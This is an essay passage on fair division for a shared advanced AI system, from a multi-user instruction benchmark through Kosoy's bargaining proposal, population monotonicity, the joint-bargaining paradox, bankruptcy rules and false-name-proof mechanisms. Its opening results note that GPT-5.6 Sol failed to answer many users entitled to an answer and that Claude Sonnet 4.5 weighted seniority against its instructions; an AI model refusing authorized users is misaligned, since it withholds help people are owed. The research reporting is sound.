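| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Helping authorized users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

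Conflict between users made nearly all the models less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2 percent of instructions correctly when the users agreed and 86.8 percent when they didn't. It almost never revealed a secret, but it failed to answer many people who had a right to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its score for protecting secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

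Scheduling meetings is the closest of the three tasks to a fair division, because all users have equal weight. It was also the hardest. To find out why, Yang and colleagues gave four older models the same calendars but let a single organizer speak for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, which means much of the difficulty came from keeping track of separate people. The absolute scores are less reliable because they depend on the language model that played the users. Replacing it with a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

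In another check relevant to the choice of weights, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. It apparently gave some weight to seniority despite its instructions. A clear distribution rule can therefore still fail if the system applying it learned a different one in training.

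In all three tasks, the researchers fixed the weights and permissions in advance, so each conflict had a correct answer. Yang and colleagues say they tested whether models follow a given policy, and they left the general problem of how to combine conflicting preferences to future work.

### Machine time and preferences about the future

The schedulers avoid the problem of combining preferences by collecting very little information about what people want. A list of required processors and memory can't express Hugo's wish that Ruth follow his religion, or Nora's horror at what Felix does with his galaxies. Freedom from envy doesn't account for such preferences either, because it compares only what people hold.

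Equal claims are also easier to justify in a cluster than with an advanced AI. Kash and colleagues consider users who contributed equally to the cluster, so each can reasonably expect to do at least as well as she would with her own part of it. Most people whose lives an advanced AI would affect will have contributed nothing to building it, so their claim to a share needs some other basis.

Mistakes also do less harm when the resource can be reused. A processor given to the wrong person today can go to someone else tomorrow. Energy can't be reassigned once someone has used it, so for resources like energy, the model in which nothing can be taken back is more realistic than one that redivides resources. However, that model requires the system to know how many users will come in total.

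The two settings differ most when a user leaves. Someone who closes an account on a shared computer no longer needs the processors, so the system can give them to others without harming her. But a person who wants a distant galaxy to remain a wilderness may still want this after she stops using the AI system, and may have asked for it because she expected to die before anyone could reach the galaxy. If the system reclaimed her share when she left, as Li and colleagues do, her wishes would no longer count by the time someone got there.

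## Fixing the list of users at launch or admitting later ones

The operator of a shared computer expects new users and can make room for them by redividing existing users' resources. In Kosoy's proposal, by contrast, the users are the people alive when the AI system starts, and nobody born or created later joins them. Later people get whatever the original users want them to have.

Kosoy gave two reasons for fixing the list of users at launch. First, the system has access only to people who already exist, and they are the only people it can reliably identify. Second, only people who already exist can support or oppose the launch, so only they need to find the bargain acceptable.

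Neither reason fully justifies a permanent cutoff. Someone born a year after the launch exists from then on, and the system could learn her preferences as well as anyone's. The argument about support would also exclude babies alive at the launch, because they can't oppose it either. Yet a baby born an hour before the launch would be a user, with a claim to at least the equivalent of a private world, while a cousin born an hour after it would have no claim.

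Kosoy answers that the cousin doesn't need one. If the original users want later people to have good lives, that wish is part of their utility functions, and the system will act on it. The wish should count even in the first stage of her two-stage procedure, which sets aside only wishes about other users.

### Power that people share and power that they keep

Collman doubted that goodwill would be enough. Many users may feel that treating later people well includes giving them a say in what the system does. He imagined that 90 percent of the original users want to repeat the bargaining from time to time and include later people in it. The other 10 percent agree only if they keep all their power in every future round. Each round then takes power only from those who share it, and Collman feared that the 10 percent would end up dominating the process. He wasn't sure that later people should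 have an equal role, but thought that designers could provide for it only at the very start.

How far this goes depends on what the newcomers do. Suppose that refusers hold 10 percent of all power at first. In each round, everyone else hands half of their power to newcomers, and a tenth of what the newcomers receive goes to people who also refuse to share. The people who share then lose 5 percent of their power to refusers in every round, so after n rounds they hold

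0.9 × 0.95ⁿ

| Rounds | Held by people who share | Held by people who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| 20 | 32.3% | 67.7% |
| 50 | 6.9% | 93.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

After 50 rounds, the original refusers still have only 10 percent of the power. Newcomers who accepted power as a gift and then kept it have another 83 percent. If all newcomers were willing to share, the refusers would stay at 10 percent. The drift toward refusers also assumes that none of them ever starts sharing. If 5 percent of the refusers' power went back each round to people who share, the two groups would settle at half each.

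Kosoy replied that the original 10 percent would keep their 10 percent forever. She wanted their support for the launch, considered this drawback acceptable, and thought any alternative would probably have even bigger problems. She also pointed out that under her proposal the users bargain only once, not in rounds, and the result settles everything, at least in the mathematical ideal that a real system would approximate.

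Users who bargain only once can still give later users a say by agreeing in advance on how to admit them. They can also foresee the drift and prevent it, for instance by handing over power on the condition that whoever receives it passes on half in the next round. The refusers would then stay at 10 percent.

Collman reached a similar conclusion and called his worry "probably silly". If designers could build a mechanism that served everyone better, the users should find it in their first bargain. If the 10 percent would reject the mechanism, building it in from the start would lose their support. He said he had meant only that the users might choose to repeat the bargaining, and he no longer thought this mattered much. He remained unsure about minds that grow, merge or overlap.

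He was right to withdraw the argument about drift, but the drawback Kosoy accepts may be larger than it sounds. Suppose ten original users have equal shares, and only one refuses to give any away. If the other nine divide what they have equally with 90 newcomers, the refuser ends up with 11 times as much as anyone else. With 9,990 newcomers, he has about 1,100 times as much. The other nine chose to be generous, so the refuser hasn't taken anything from them. But later people would live in a very unequal world because of a decision they had no part in.

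### What a newcomer may cost the others

If newcomers become users, some existing users may have to give up part of their share. The economist William Thomson began the systematic study of this problem in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983). He proposed that if supporting a new member requires sacrifices, everyone in the group should contribute. The formal requirement, called population monotonicity, is that no existing user gains when a newcomer joins and the resources stay the same.

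Let S be the set of outcomes open to the original users and T the set open to the enlarged group, with everyone's fallback at 0. The resources count as unchanged if the outcomes in T that give the newcomer 0 offer the original users exactly what S does. If Fᵢ is the utility that the rule gives user i, population monotonicity requires

Fᵢ(T) ≤ Fᵢ(S) for every original user i

*Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) describes population monotonicity as a form of solidarity. The paper assumes that a newcomer's claims are as legitimate as everyone else's. Meeting those claims will usually hurt some of the original users, and population monotonicity requires that none of the other original users gain from the change.

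For example, suppose Greta and Henrik split one unit of a resource equally, and each wants as much of it as possible. Then Iris becomes a user. She wants nothing for herself but thinks Greta deserves 60 percent and Henrik 40 percent. Her utility is 1 if they get exactly that and 0 otherwise. The system may choose between divisions at random.

| Rule | Greta | Henrik | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Iris arrives, all three rules | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
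| Nash solution | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imai's version of Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Let p be the probability of Iris's preferred division. Greta and Henrik can each still get 0.5 on average as long as p is at most 5/6, since the system can give Henrik everything in the remaining cases. Above 5/6, Greta must get at least 0.6p, and the product of the three utilities is

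0.6p × (1 − 0.6p) × p

This keeps growing until p reaches 1, so the Nash solution always chooses the 60/40 split. Iris brings no new resources, but Greta gains 0.1 from her arrival while Henrik loses 0.1, which violates population monotonicity.

Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, all three users have a maximum of 1 and must get the same fraction of it. Greta and Henrik can't both get more than half, so Iris can't get more than half either. The system could toss a coin to choose between the 60/40 split and its reverse. No user gains by making another worse off, but Iris gets less than she could have without hurting the others. Imai's version avoids this waste by giving the resource entirely to Henrik one time in six and otherwise choosing the 60/40 split, so that Iris gets 0.83.

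Thomson proved that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies population monotonicity, efficiency, independence of scale, anonymity and continuity together. Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on which user is which, and continuity means that a small change in the feasible set changes the result only slightly. Efficiency here can only mean that no other outcome is better for everybody, since the example shows that the rule can miss a change that helps one user and harms no one.

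The proof for two users is short. Their utilities can be rescaled so that both maxima are 1, which makes the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome (t, t) for some t. The next step uses a problem with three users in a circle, where any two neighbours face the original problem if the third gets nothing, and all three can also get t at once. The three positions are interchangeable, and one can check that no outcome gives all three more than t, so each must get t by anonymity and efficiency. By population monotonicity, if one of them had never joined, the other two would have had at least t each. Neither can have more than t unless the other has less, so they get exactly (t, t).

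### When solidarity requires waste

Imai's version recovers the wasted value in the example, but it can violate population monotonicity in other cases. Suppose a system can follow one of two policies or choose between them at random. The first gives Greta a utility of 1 and Henrik 0, and the second gives Greta 0.75 and Henrik 1. With only these two users, the system follows the first policy a fifth of the time, and each gets 0.8. Then Iris joins, and she gets 1 from the first policy and 0 from the second. Under Imai's rule, the system now follows each policy half the time, so Henrik and Iris get 0.5 each and Greta's utility rises to 0.875.

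The ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would reduce Greta to 0.5 as well, even though this helps neither Henrik nor Iris. The system would have to make Greta worse off on purpose, just to keep her from benefiting from someone else's arrival.

No rule that agrees with Kalai–Smorodinsky for two users can avoid this problem. To keep Greta at 0.8 or less without destroying anything, the system could follow the first policy no more than a fifth of the time, which would leave Henrik with at least 0.8. But if Henrik and Iris had been the original users, they would have had 0.5 each, and Henrik would have gained from Greta's arrival. A system that uses the rule should therefore probably let people like Greta keep what they gain by luck, and treat population monotonicity as a reason against making Henrik bear the whole loss.

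The requirement also depends on the assumption that newcomers bring nothing. Thomson (2009) acknowledges in *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population* that new people may bring resources or change what the others can have, but he concentrates on fixed resources because he thinks this special case reveals a lot about the merits of different rules. When arrivals create new opportunities, economists often reverse the requirement. Dogan's *Population monotonicity and egalitarianism* uses the same name for the condition that nobody is worse off when others join.

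Children born after the launch won't add to the supply of matter and energy, so Thomson's assumption fits those resources, but it doesn't fit everything users want. If Greta wants a grandchild, she gains when the grandchild is born, and it would be absurd to take something from her to cancel that gain. Kosoy relies on such wishes to protect later people. Solidarity makes most sense for the part of each user's share that serves only that user.

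### Users who leave with their shares

Users can also leave the list, and what should happen then depends on what they take with them. Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, describes population monotonicity in terms of people who give up all their claims and leave with nothing, in which case those who stay should not get less than before. A user may instead leave with what the bargain gave her. For example, a woman who has secured a wilderness may want the system to preserve it after she dies. Under a consistent rule, the others can then bargain again without any change in their utilities. Treutlein liked this property of the Nash solution.

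Lensberg's *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare* (1985) developed this requirement from Harsanyi's argument that a person should reject a tentative agreement if the usual rule for two people would entitle him to a concession from another member of the group.

Suppose Iris leaves the Nash bargain and keeps her utility of 1. The 60/40 split is the only division that still satisfies her, so Greta and Henrik keep what they have. The same holds in general because the product of everyone's utilities includes the product for any smaller group as a factor. If Greta and Henrik could raise their own product without changing Iris's utility, they would also raise the product for all three, which was already at its maximum.

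The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution isn't consistent. If Greta leaves with 0.5, Henrik can still have at most 0.5, but Iris can have 0.83 at the same time, so the rule now gives her 0.83. Imai's version isn't consistent either. If Iris leaves with her 0.83, Greta can have at most 2/3 and Henrik at most 1/2. The rule measures each user's utility relative to these maximums, so it now gives Greta 0.57 and Henrik 0.43, instead of 0.5 each.

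Driesen doesn't consider such a change unreasonable if the rule is meant to describe real negotiations. People's demands depend partly on the best result they can hope for, and Iris's departure with her share has lowered that result more for Henrik than for Greta. In *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (2016), he therefore requires consistency between two remaining users only if their best possible results have fallen in the same proportion. Combined with several standard axioms, this weaker condition leads to a family of rules that includes Imai's. The defence is less convincing for a system that has promised people particular shares, because Henrik has done nothing to deserve a smaller share and Iris has taken only what the agreement gave her.

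### A second route to the Nash solution

Lensberg's theorem about the Nash solution replaces Nash's disputed condition on irrelevant alternatives with consistency and otherwise keeps nearly the same axioms. *Stability and the Nash solution* (1989) points out that the two conditions play similar roles in the proofs but have quite different moral meanings. Someone can think that Dan should get compensation for giving up an attractive option and still believe that a settled agreement should survive when one party leaves with her share.

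If we assume only that a user who faces nobody else takes the best option available, consistency implies that groups bargain efficiently. Suppose an agreement could be changed to help Henrik without hurting anyone. If everyone else took their shares and left, Henrik would make that change, and his utility would rise. Consistency requires his utility to stay the same, so the agreement can't have allowed such an improvement.

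If the system may compare utilities between people, other consistent rules become possible. Lensberg showed that any rule that is efficient, continuous and consistent for pairs of users maximizes a sum

f₁(u₁) + f₂(u₂) + … + fₙ(uₙ)

in which each function fᵢ rises with user i's utility and stays the same whoever else is present. Suppose the rule also treats users alike, and multiplying everyone's utility by the same number doesn't change the choice. Every user then has the same function, which is either the logarithm of u or has the form

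f(u) = uᵃ / a, with a below 1 and not equal to 0

The number a determines how much the rule favours users with low utility. As a approaches 1, the rule approaches the equally weighted sum, and as a approaches 0, it approaches the Nash solution, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of users' utilities. As a becomes more negative, the rule approaches one that considers only the worst-off user. If the rule's choices must not change when any one user's utility is rescaled, only the logarithm qualifies.

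Lensberg was interested in public services, such as electricity companies and universities, that each serve some of a country's people. If each service tries to be fair to its own clients, the services' decisions can fit a single standard of fairness for the whole country only if that standard is consistent. An AI system that runs as many separate copies, each serving a small group, would face the same problem. With a sum of this kind, each copy can check that a division within its group is fair using information about that group alone. But Lensberg's result doesn't guarantee that separate decisions will produce the best overall outcome, since the groups still have to divide resources among themselves.

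Leximin is another consistent rule. Like Imai's rule, it raises the lowest results first, but it compares the utilities themselves instead of fractions of each user's maximum. Lensberg showed that leximin is the only efficient, anonymous and consistent rule under which no user loses when the options expand in that user's favour.

Leximin's weakness is its sensitivity to small errors. In one of Lensberg's examples, three people can have up to 1, 2 and 3 units of utility, all at the same time, and leximin gives each of them their maximum. If we round off the corners of the feasible set very slightly, so that giving anyone their last bit of utility slightly reduces what the others can get, leximin gives all three about 1. A system that estimates utilities from people's behaviour could make an error of that size, and two people would then lose half or more of what they should have received.

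### Solidarity or consistency

The egalitarian solution gives every user the same gain over the fallback and makes that gain as large as possible. It also requires utilities that can be compared across users. According to *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution*, a chapter in the same book as the 1989 theorems, this rule is the only one that satisfies population monotonicity if the condition on irrelevant alternatives replaces independence of scale. The table lists the main results. Every rule in it also treats users alike and is efficient, but the two that satisfy population monotonicity may miss improvements that would help only some users.

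| Requirement on changes to the list | Main additional requirements | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Population monotonicity | Independence of scale, continuity | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| Population monotonicity | Irrelevant alternatives, continuity | Egalitarian |
| Consistency | Independence of scale | Nash |
| Consistency | Nobody loses when options expand in their favour | Leximin |

A designer who can't compare utilities between people therefore has to choose between consistency and population monotonicity. Consistency leads to the Nash solution, which violates population monotonicity, as Iris's arrival shows. The egalitarian solution comes closer to satisfying both, and *Population Monotonicity, Weak Stability, and the Egalitarian solution* shows that it meets a weaker form of consistency. But the egalitarian solution's outcome depends on how the designer measures utility. If Iris's utility for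 her favourite division were 2 instead of 1, she would need only half the probability of that division to get the same 0.5.

Thomson and Lensberg (1989) conclude that the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions remain the three central rules when the number of people varies. For an AI system, the choice could depend on whether new users can join after launch. If they can't, existing users may still die or withdraw and leave wishes behind, so consistency matters more. If they can, there is a stronger case for sharing the burden of their arrival. Kosoy prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky but closes the list at launch, so her proposal makes no use of the rule's advantage in sharing that burden.

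### Who would want to admit newcomers

These theorems assume that the newcomer has a valid claim. If the existing users decide whom to admit, their own interests will influence them. Under the Nash solution, Greta would vote to admit Iris and Henrik would vote against it.

The conflict is sharper if newcomers take sides. Suppose Greta wants a distant galaxy to remain wild, Henrik wants people to settle it, and the system can only choose the probability p that it stays wild. With two users, both rules set p at one half. If nine newcomers share Greta's view, the Nash solution maximizes

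p¹⁰ × (1 − p)

and p rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent. Each side therefore has a reason to admit its allies and keep out its opponents. (A user who could make copies of herself wouldn't even have to look for allies.)

Kalai–Smorodinsky keeps p at one half however many newcomers agree with Greta. She gains nothing by recruiting them, but Henrik would keep half of the influence even if a billion newcomers sided with her. Members of a large new generation could reasonably object that this gives far too much weight to one person who happened to be alive at the launch. If they should count as users at all, their number should probably matter.

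Population monotonicity doesn't solve the problem of admission either. It removes the reason to recruit allies, but selfish users would also have no reason to vote to admit anyone, because an arrival can only leave the existing users where they were or make them worse off. To expand the list, the users would have to commit to a rule for admission beforehand or care about later people.

People who own resources can also manipulate the list without a vote. *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* (Thomson, 2012) describes several ways to distort an allocation by changing who takes part. A participant can withdraw with his resources, or invite an outsider and let her use some of them. A system that checks only whether people report their preferences honestly would miss both.

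### Reserving a share for later people

The original users could also bargain once and set aside part of the resources for people who come later. Suppose eight billion users keep half of everything and reserve the other half. Each later person gets as much as an original user if eight billion follow, but only a hundredth as much if 800 billion do.

The alternative is to promise each later person a certain fraction of an equal share. Segal-Halevi, whose method lets existing owners keep part of what they hold while newcomers get a minimum, also calculated how much such promises can lower the total value people receive. Suppose everyone values all the resources together at 1 and cares only about their own share. If each person must get at least a fraction r of an equal share, the total value can still be at least 1 − r times the highest total possible without that promise. When r is one half,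 for example, the promise lowers the highest possible total by at most half. The proof starts with the division that has the highest total and lets everyone keep the fraction 1 − r of what they have in it.

A fixed reserve for later people protects the original users from population growth, but each later person gets less as the population grows. Promising each person a minimum protects later people better, but each birth then reduces what is available to everyone else. The original users would have a reason to limit births, and people who want many descendants could have them supported partly from others' shares. Under a fixed reserve, that support would come from the shares of later people, who can't take part in the bargain that sets the reserve's size.

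## Users who split, merge or pool their claims

Having children adds real people to the list of users, but users can also change the list's length by registering under several names or by agreeing to bargain as one. Under most rules, such changes alter how resources are divided, though not always in the direction one would expect.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have one unit of a resource to divide. Each wants as much of it as possible, and if they can't agree, nobody gets anything. The Nash solution gives each of them a third. Now Alice and Bob decide to bargain as a single user and share the proceeds equally. The system now has two users and gives each half, so Alice and Bob end up with a quarter each, while Carol's share rises from a third to a half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same shares in both cases.

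Harsanyi pointed this out in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox. It is surprising because workers form unions to get more, not less. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) cites Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation that a group that merges exchanges several "rights to talk" for one. Here, nobody can get anything unless everyone agrees, so Alice and Bob start with two of the three vetoes and give one up by merging.

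Merging can pay if smaller groups can achieve something on their own, as Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, also show. Vidal-Puga discusses an example in which three people can earn about 5.19 together, and the first two can earn 1 each alone. If those two could earn 2.5 as a pair, bargaining as one would raise each one's share from about 1.22 to 1.25. If the pair could earn only 2, which is no more than they earn separately, bargaining as one would lower each share from about 1.14 to 1.13. (The calculation uses the Owen value, which extends the Shapley value to people who bargain in groups.)

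Chae and Heidhues turned the paradox into an explicit rule for groups. Let gᵢ be user i's gain over the fallback and cᵢ the number of people in user i's group. Their rule maximizes

g₁^(1/c₁) × g₂^(1/c₂) × … × gₙ^(1/cₙ)

Alice and Bob each have an exponent of one half and Carol has an exponent of 1, so the pair counts as much as she does, and a group of a thousand would count no more. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues show in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* that five other solutions, designed by economists for more general games between groups, also give this result when nothing is possible unless everyone agrees. They think the paradox matters less if people can't leave their group, as when countries made up of local governments negotiate over greenhouse gases.

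If people can leave, the group may dissolve. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, study a model in which each member of a group decides whether to stay or to bargain alone. Suppose three members and one outsider bargain over one unit of a resource. The group counts as one bargainer and gets half, so each member has a sixth. A member who leaves becomes one of three bargainers and gets a third, while the two who stay still have a sixth each. One of them then leaves too, and all four people get a quarter each. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that if members come and go one at a time, each following their own interest, they always reach a point where nobody wants to move, which in this example happens only once the group has dissolved.

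### Letting a group keep its members' weight

Vidal-Puga proposed to remove the paradox by letting people keep their right to talk when they join a group. In his model, each group selects a representative, and chance decides whose proposal the groups consider, with probability proportional to group size. In the example with the total of 5.19, bargaining as one now raises each member's share from about 1.14 to 1.17, even if the pair could earn only 2. In a later version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) reports that the paradox disappears in all convex games, in which a person adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one within it.

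Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derived a whole family of rules from axioms. In each of them, the bargaining power of a group with c members is proportional to

cᵅ

for some constant α that is at least 0. If shares follow bargaining power, Alice and Bob together get 2ᵅ/(2ᵅ + 1) of the unit.

| Value of α | Share of Alice and Bob together | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
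| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

Merging leaves Alice and Bob worse off if α is below 1 and better off if it is above 1. Bargaining together gives them the same result as bargaining separately only when α is exactly 1.

But any value above 0 gives a group a reason to recruit members, even useless ones. Suppose Alice and Bob can earn one unit only by working together, and would normally get half each. If Alice forms a group with Zed, who contributes nothing, Vidal-Puga's formula gives the group 2/3 of the unit (7/12 to Alice and 1/12 to Zed), and Bob's share drops to 1/3. Vidal-Puga accepts this because someone who contributes nothing may still have bargaining power that strengthens the group they join. That may be true if Zed is a real person, but Zed could also be a second account that Alice controls.

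In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai questions whether a group has to act as one bargainer. Alice and Bob could sign a contract to share their total and still negotiate separately. Imai had already shown, with Naoki Watanabe, that such contracts change nothing if everyone's utility is proportional to what they get. Alice and Bob would then keep their two thirds, and the paradox would disappear. A system could apply this by letting users form partnerships while keeping their separate places on the list.

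If users are cautious, however, they can use the contracts to gain at other users' expense. In Imai's example, one user's utility is the amount he gets, and two others have the square root of the amount as their utility. The Nash solution gives the first user a half and the others a quarter each. If the two cautious users bargain as one, they get only a third between them. But they could agree to pay one of them an amount that grows with the square of their total. Her utility is then proportional to the total, so she bargains as if she weren't cautious, and the two of them get two thirds.

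A group's internal rules can also affect its share. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that must each ratify a deal, as countries ratify a treaty. In this model, a group's total share doesn't depend on its size, but it rises with the majority the group requires for ratification. Users who wanted more from an AI system could therefore require a larger majority to accept a deal, without changing the size of their group.

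### One user who becomes many

The joint-bargaining paradox also works in reverse. If two users lose by becoming one, then one user may gain by becoming two. In the dispute between Greta, who wants a wilderness, and Henrik, who wants cities, Greta could gain influence under the Nash solution by recruiting allies. She could also invent them by registering as k users who all report her goal. If each user's utility is the fraction of the resources that their goal receives, and the wilderness gets the fraction p, the rule maximizes

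pᵏ × (1 − p)

A small increase in p raises the first factor at the relative rate k/p and lowers the second at the relative rate 1/(1 − p). These rates are equal when

p = k/(k + 1)

Greta's goal gets half of the resources with one registration, two thirds with two, and 99 percent with 99. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it half regardless of the number of registrations, just as it did when Greta's allies were real people.

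This protection depends on what the extra users claim to want. If each of the k users says she wants resources only for herself, the system can no longer satisfy them all with the same unit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives each of the k + 1 users an equal share, so the group gets k/(k + 1). A user could therefore exploit this rule by registering false users with separate, selfish wishes and collecting their shares afterwards.

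| Rule | Share of k users with one common goal | Share of k users who each want their own |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | Everything, if k is at least 2 | Any division ties |
| Nash solution | k/(k + 1) | k/(k + 1) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | k/(k + 1) |
| Equal ownership | k/(k + 1) | k/(k + 1) |
| A randomly chosen user decides | k/(k + 1) | k/(k + 1) |

In the first column, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution resists duplication only because it doesn't depend on how many users share a goal. It therefore gives nine people who independently came to care about the wilderness no more weight than one person with nine accounts.

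A cleverer formula of the same type can't solve this problem. The nine people and the nine accounts have the same reported utility functions, feasible set and fallbacks, so any rule that uses only these must give both groups the same answer. If it gives nine people more influence than one, it also gives someone with nine accounts more influence than someone with one. To treat the two cases differently, the system needs a fact from outside the bargaining problem, such as who controls each account or how large a claim each account carries.

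### Claims that add up

Economists have studied how to use claims of different sizes in what they call bankruptcy problems. A firm has failed, its assets are worth E, and its creditors have claims of d₁, d₂ and so on, which add up to a total D that is at least as large as E. The proportional rule gives each creditor

dᵢ × E/D

De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, asked which rules creditors can exploit by merging or splitting their claims. For example, a married couple might appear as one creditor, or a bank might divide its claim among its subsidiaries.

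Users can exploit the Talmudic rule, which the economists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied, by splitting or merging their claims. When the assets cover less than half of the total claims, the rule gives everyone the same amount, up to half of their claim. When the assets cover more than half, everyone loses the same amount, up to half of their claim.

- If the assets are worth 400, the creditors get 50, 100, 125 and 125. The last one can divide her claim into two claims of 200. Each of these gets 87.5, so she has 175 instead of 125.
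- If the assets are worth 700, the creditors get about 50, 117, 217 and 317. The first two can merge into one creditor with a claim of 300, who gets 200 instead of the 167 they had between them.

Rules that equalize gains as far as possible favour splitting, because each additional name receives an equal share. Rules that equalize losses as far as possible favour merging, because a pair then bears one loss instead of two. De Frutos proved that the proportional rule is the only one that gives creditors no reason to split or merge their claims.

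In the first step of the proof, all creditors except one merge. Their total award must stay the same, so the remaining creditor's award must too. It can therefore depend only on her own claim, the total of all claims and the value of the assets. De Frutos next shows that creditors with equal claims must get equal awards. Suppose a creditor holds three tenths of all claims. If all the claims are split into ten equal ones, each must get a tenth of the assets. Three of them are hers, so she gets three tenths. The same argument covers every share that is a ratio of two whole numbers. Any other share lies between two such ratios, which can be as close together as one likes. Since a larger claim must get more, the award for that share must be proportional too.

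Barry O'Neill had reached the same conclusion in 1982 with additional assumptions, including that creditors with equal claims get equal awards and that the rule is continuous at one or more points. De Frutos showed that these assumptions either follow from the ban on profitable merging and splitting or are unnecessary. Calleja et al. (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, showed that if all claims are positive rational numbers, it is enough to rule out gains from merging and splitting by identical creditors. This is the relevant case for a user who registers many identical accounts.

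The result depends on a list of creditors that can grow and shrink. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, consider a fixed list, where creditors can only transfer parts of their claims to one another. Such transfers can also benefit them. Suppose three creditors claim 1, 3 and 3, the assets are worth 6, and the system uses max-min fairness with each claim as an upper limit. They get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of his claim to the first, all three get 2. The first two then have 4 between them instead of 3.5, so both can gain if the first makes a side payment to the second.

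On a fixed list, the proportional rule is no longer the only one that prevents people from gaining by shifting claims among themselves. An equal split also prevents it, because it ignores claims. Ju and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, every rule immune to such shifts gives each person the sum of two parts. One part may depend on who the person is but not on the size of her individual claim, and the other is proportional to her claim. Only the proportional rule remains if the awards must also add up to the available amount and someone with a claim of zero must get nothing. An equal split gives a share even to someone with a claim of zero, so it fails on an open list, where people can add names with no claims behind them.

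### Where the claims come from

The proportional rule can be extended to users who disagree about policies as well as resources. If wᵢ is the size of user i's claim, the system can maximize the product

g₁^(w₁) × g₂^(w₂) × … × gₙ^(wₙ)

Suppose Greta and Henrik each have a claim of 1. If Greta splits her claim equally among nine accounts with the same goal, each account has a claim of 1/9. The nine exponents add up to 1, so the wilderness still gets half. But if nine people share a goal and each has a claim of 1, their exponents add up to 9 and the goal gets 90 percent. Alice and Bob can also merge without loss, because their joint account has a claim of 2 and gets two thirds of the unit. When users only want resources for themselves, the rule divides the resources in proportion to their claims.

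The Chae–Heidhues rule is the special case in which a group has a total claim of 1, whatever its size. Limiting the group's claim this way is a sensible precaution if one person invented all the members, but it is a paradox if they are separate people who joined forces. People who disagree about how to treat groups therefore mostly disagree about how large a group's total claim should be.

In a bankruptcy, the claims exist before anyone divides the assets, so a bank that splits its loan among ten subsidiaries is still owed the same total. An AI system has no comparable record of its users' claims. If it gives every account a claim of 1, a user who opens a second account gains a second claim, and the proportional rule becomes an equal split among accounts. De Frutos's theorem doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes that the parts of a split claim add up to the original.

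A system could base claims on how much money or hardware each user contributed, as a shared cluster does. Users then gain nothing by splitting a contribution among several accounts, because the parts add up to the same total. However, rich users get most of the influence, and anyone who contributed nothing gets none. If every person should instead have an equal claim, the system has to know how many people it is serving. If users can be copied, it also needs a rule for whether each copy inherits a fraction of the original's claim or gets a full claim of its own.

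### False names

If a system can't verify who is behind an account, its designers can look for rules under which users gain nothing from extra accounts. The computer scientist Makoto Yokoo and his colleagues Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara began this line of research with online auctions. They call a mechanism false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names.

Suppose a company auctions two blocks of machine time. Alice values each block at $6 and both at $12. Bob needs both blocks for his job and values them together at $8. The standard auction for such cases, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, assigns the blocks to maximize their total value and charges each winner the value the other bidders lose because she took part. Alice wins both blocks and pays $8, the value Bob would have had without her. A bidder with one name has no reason to lie in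 this auction. But Alice can bid $6 for the first block under one name and $6 for the second under another. Without the first name, the highest total value for the other bidders would be Bob's $8. With it, the second name gets a value of $6, so the first name pays the $2 difference. The second name also pays $2, and Alice gets both blocks for $4.

Yokoo and colleagues proved in 2004 that no auction for combinations of goods can be false-name-proof, always send the goods where their total value is highest, and never leave an honest bidder worse off for taking part. The company could sell both blocks as a single package to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. Extra names would then only raise the price Alice pays. But if two different people each wanted one block at $6, Bob would win the package with his $8 bid, even though the blocks are worth $12 to the other two together.

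Votes are harder to protect than purchases, because a voter doesn't pay for each extra vote. In 2008 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer studied voting rules under which nobody can gain from casting extra votes or lose by taking part. He found that the best such rule for two options, if it must treat them alike, is to choose an option if every vote supports it and otherwise toss a fair coin. Like Kalai–Smorodinsky in the case of Greta and Henrik, this rule resists false names by ignoring how many people are on each side.

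### What proof of personhood can contribute

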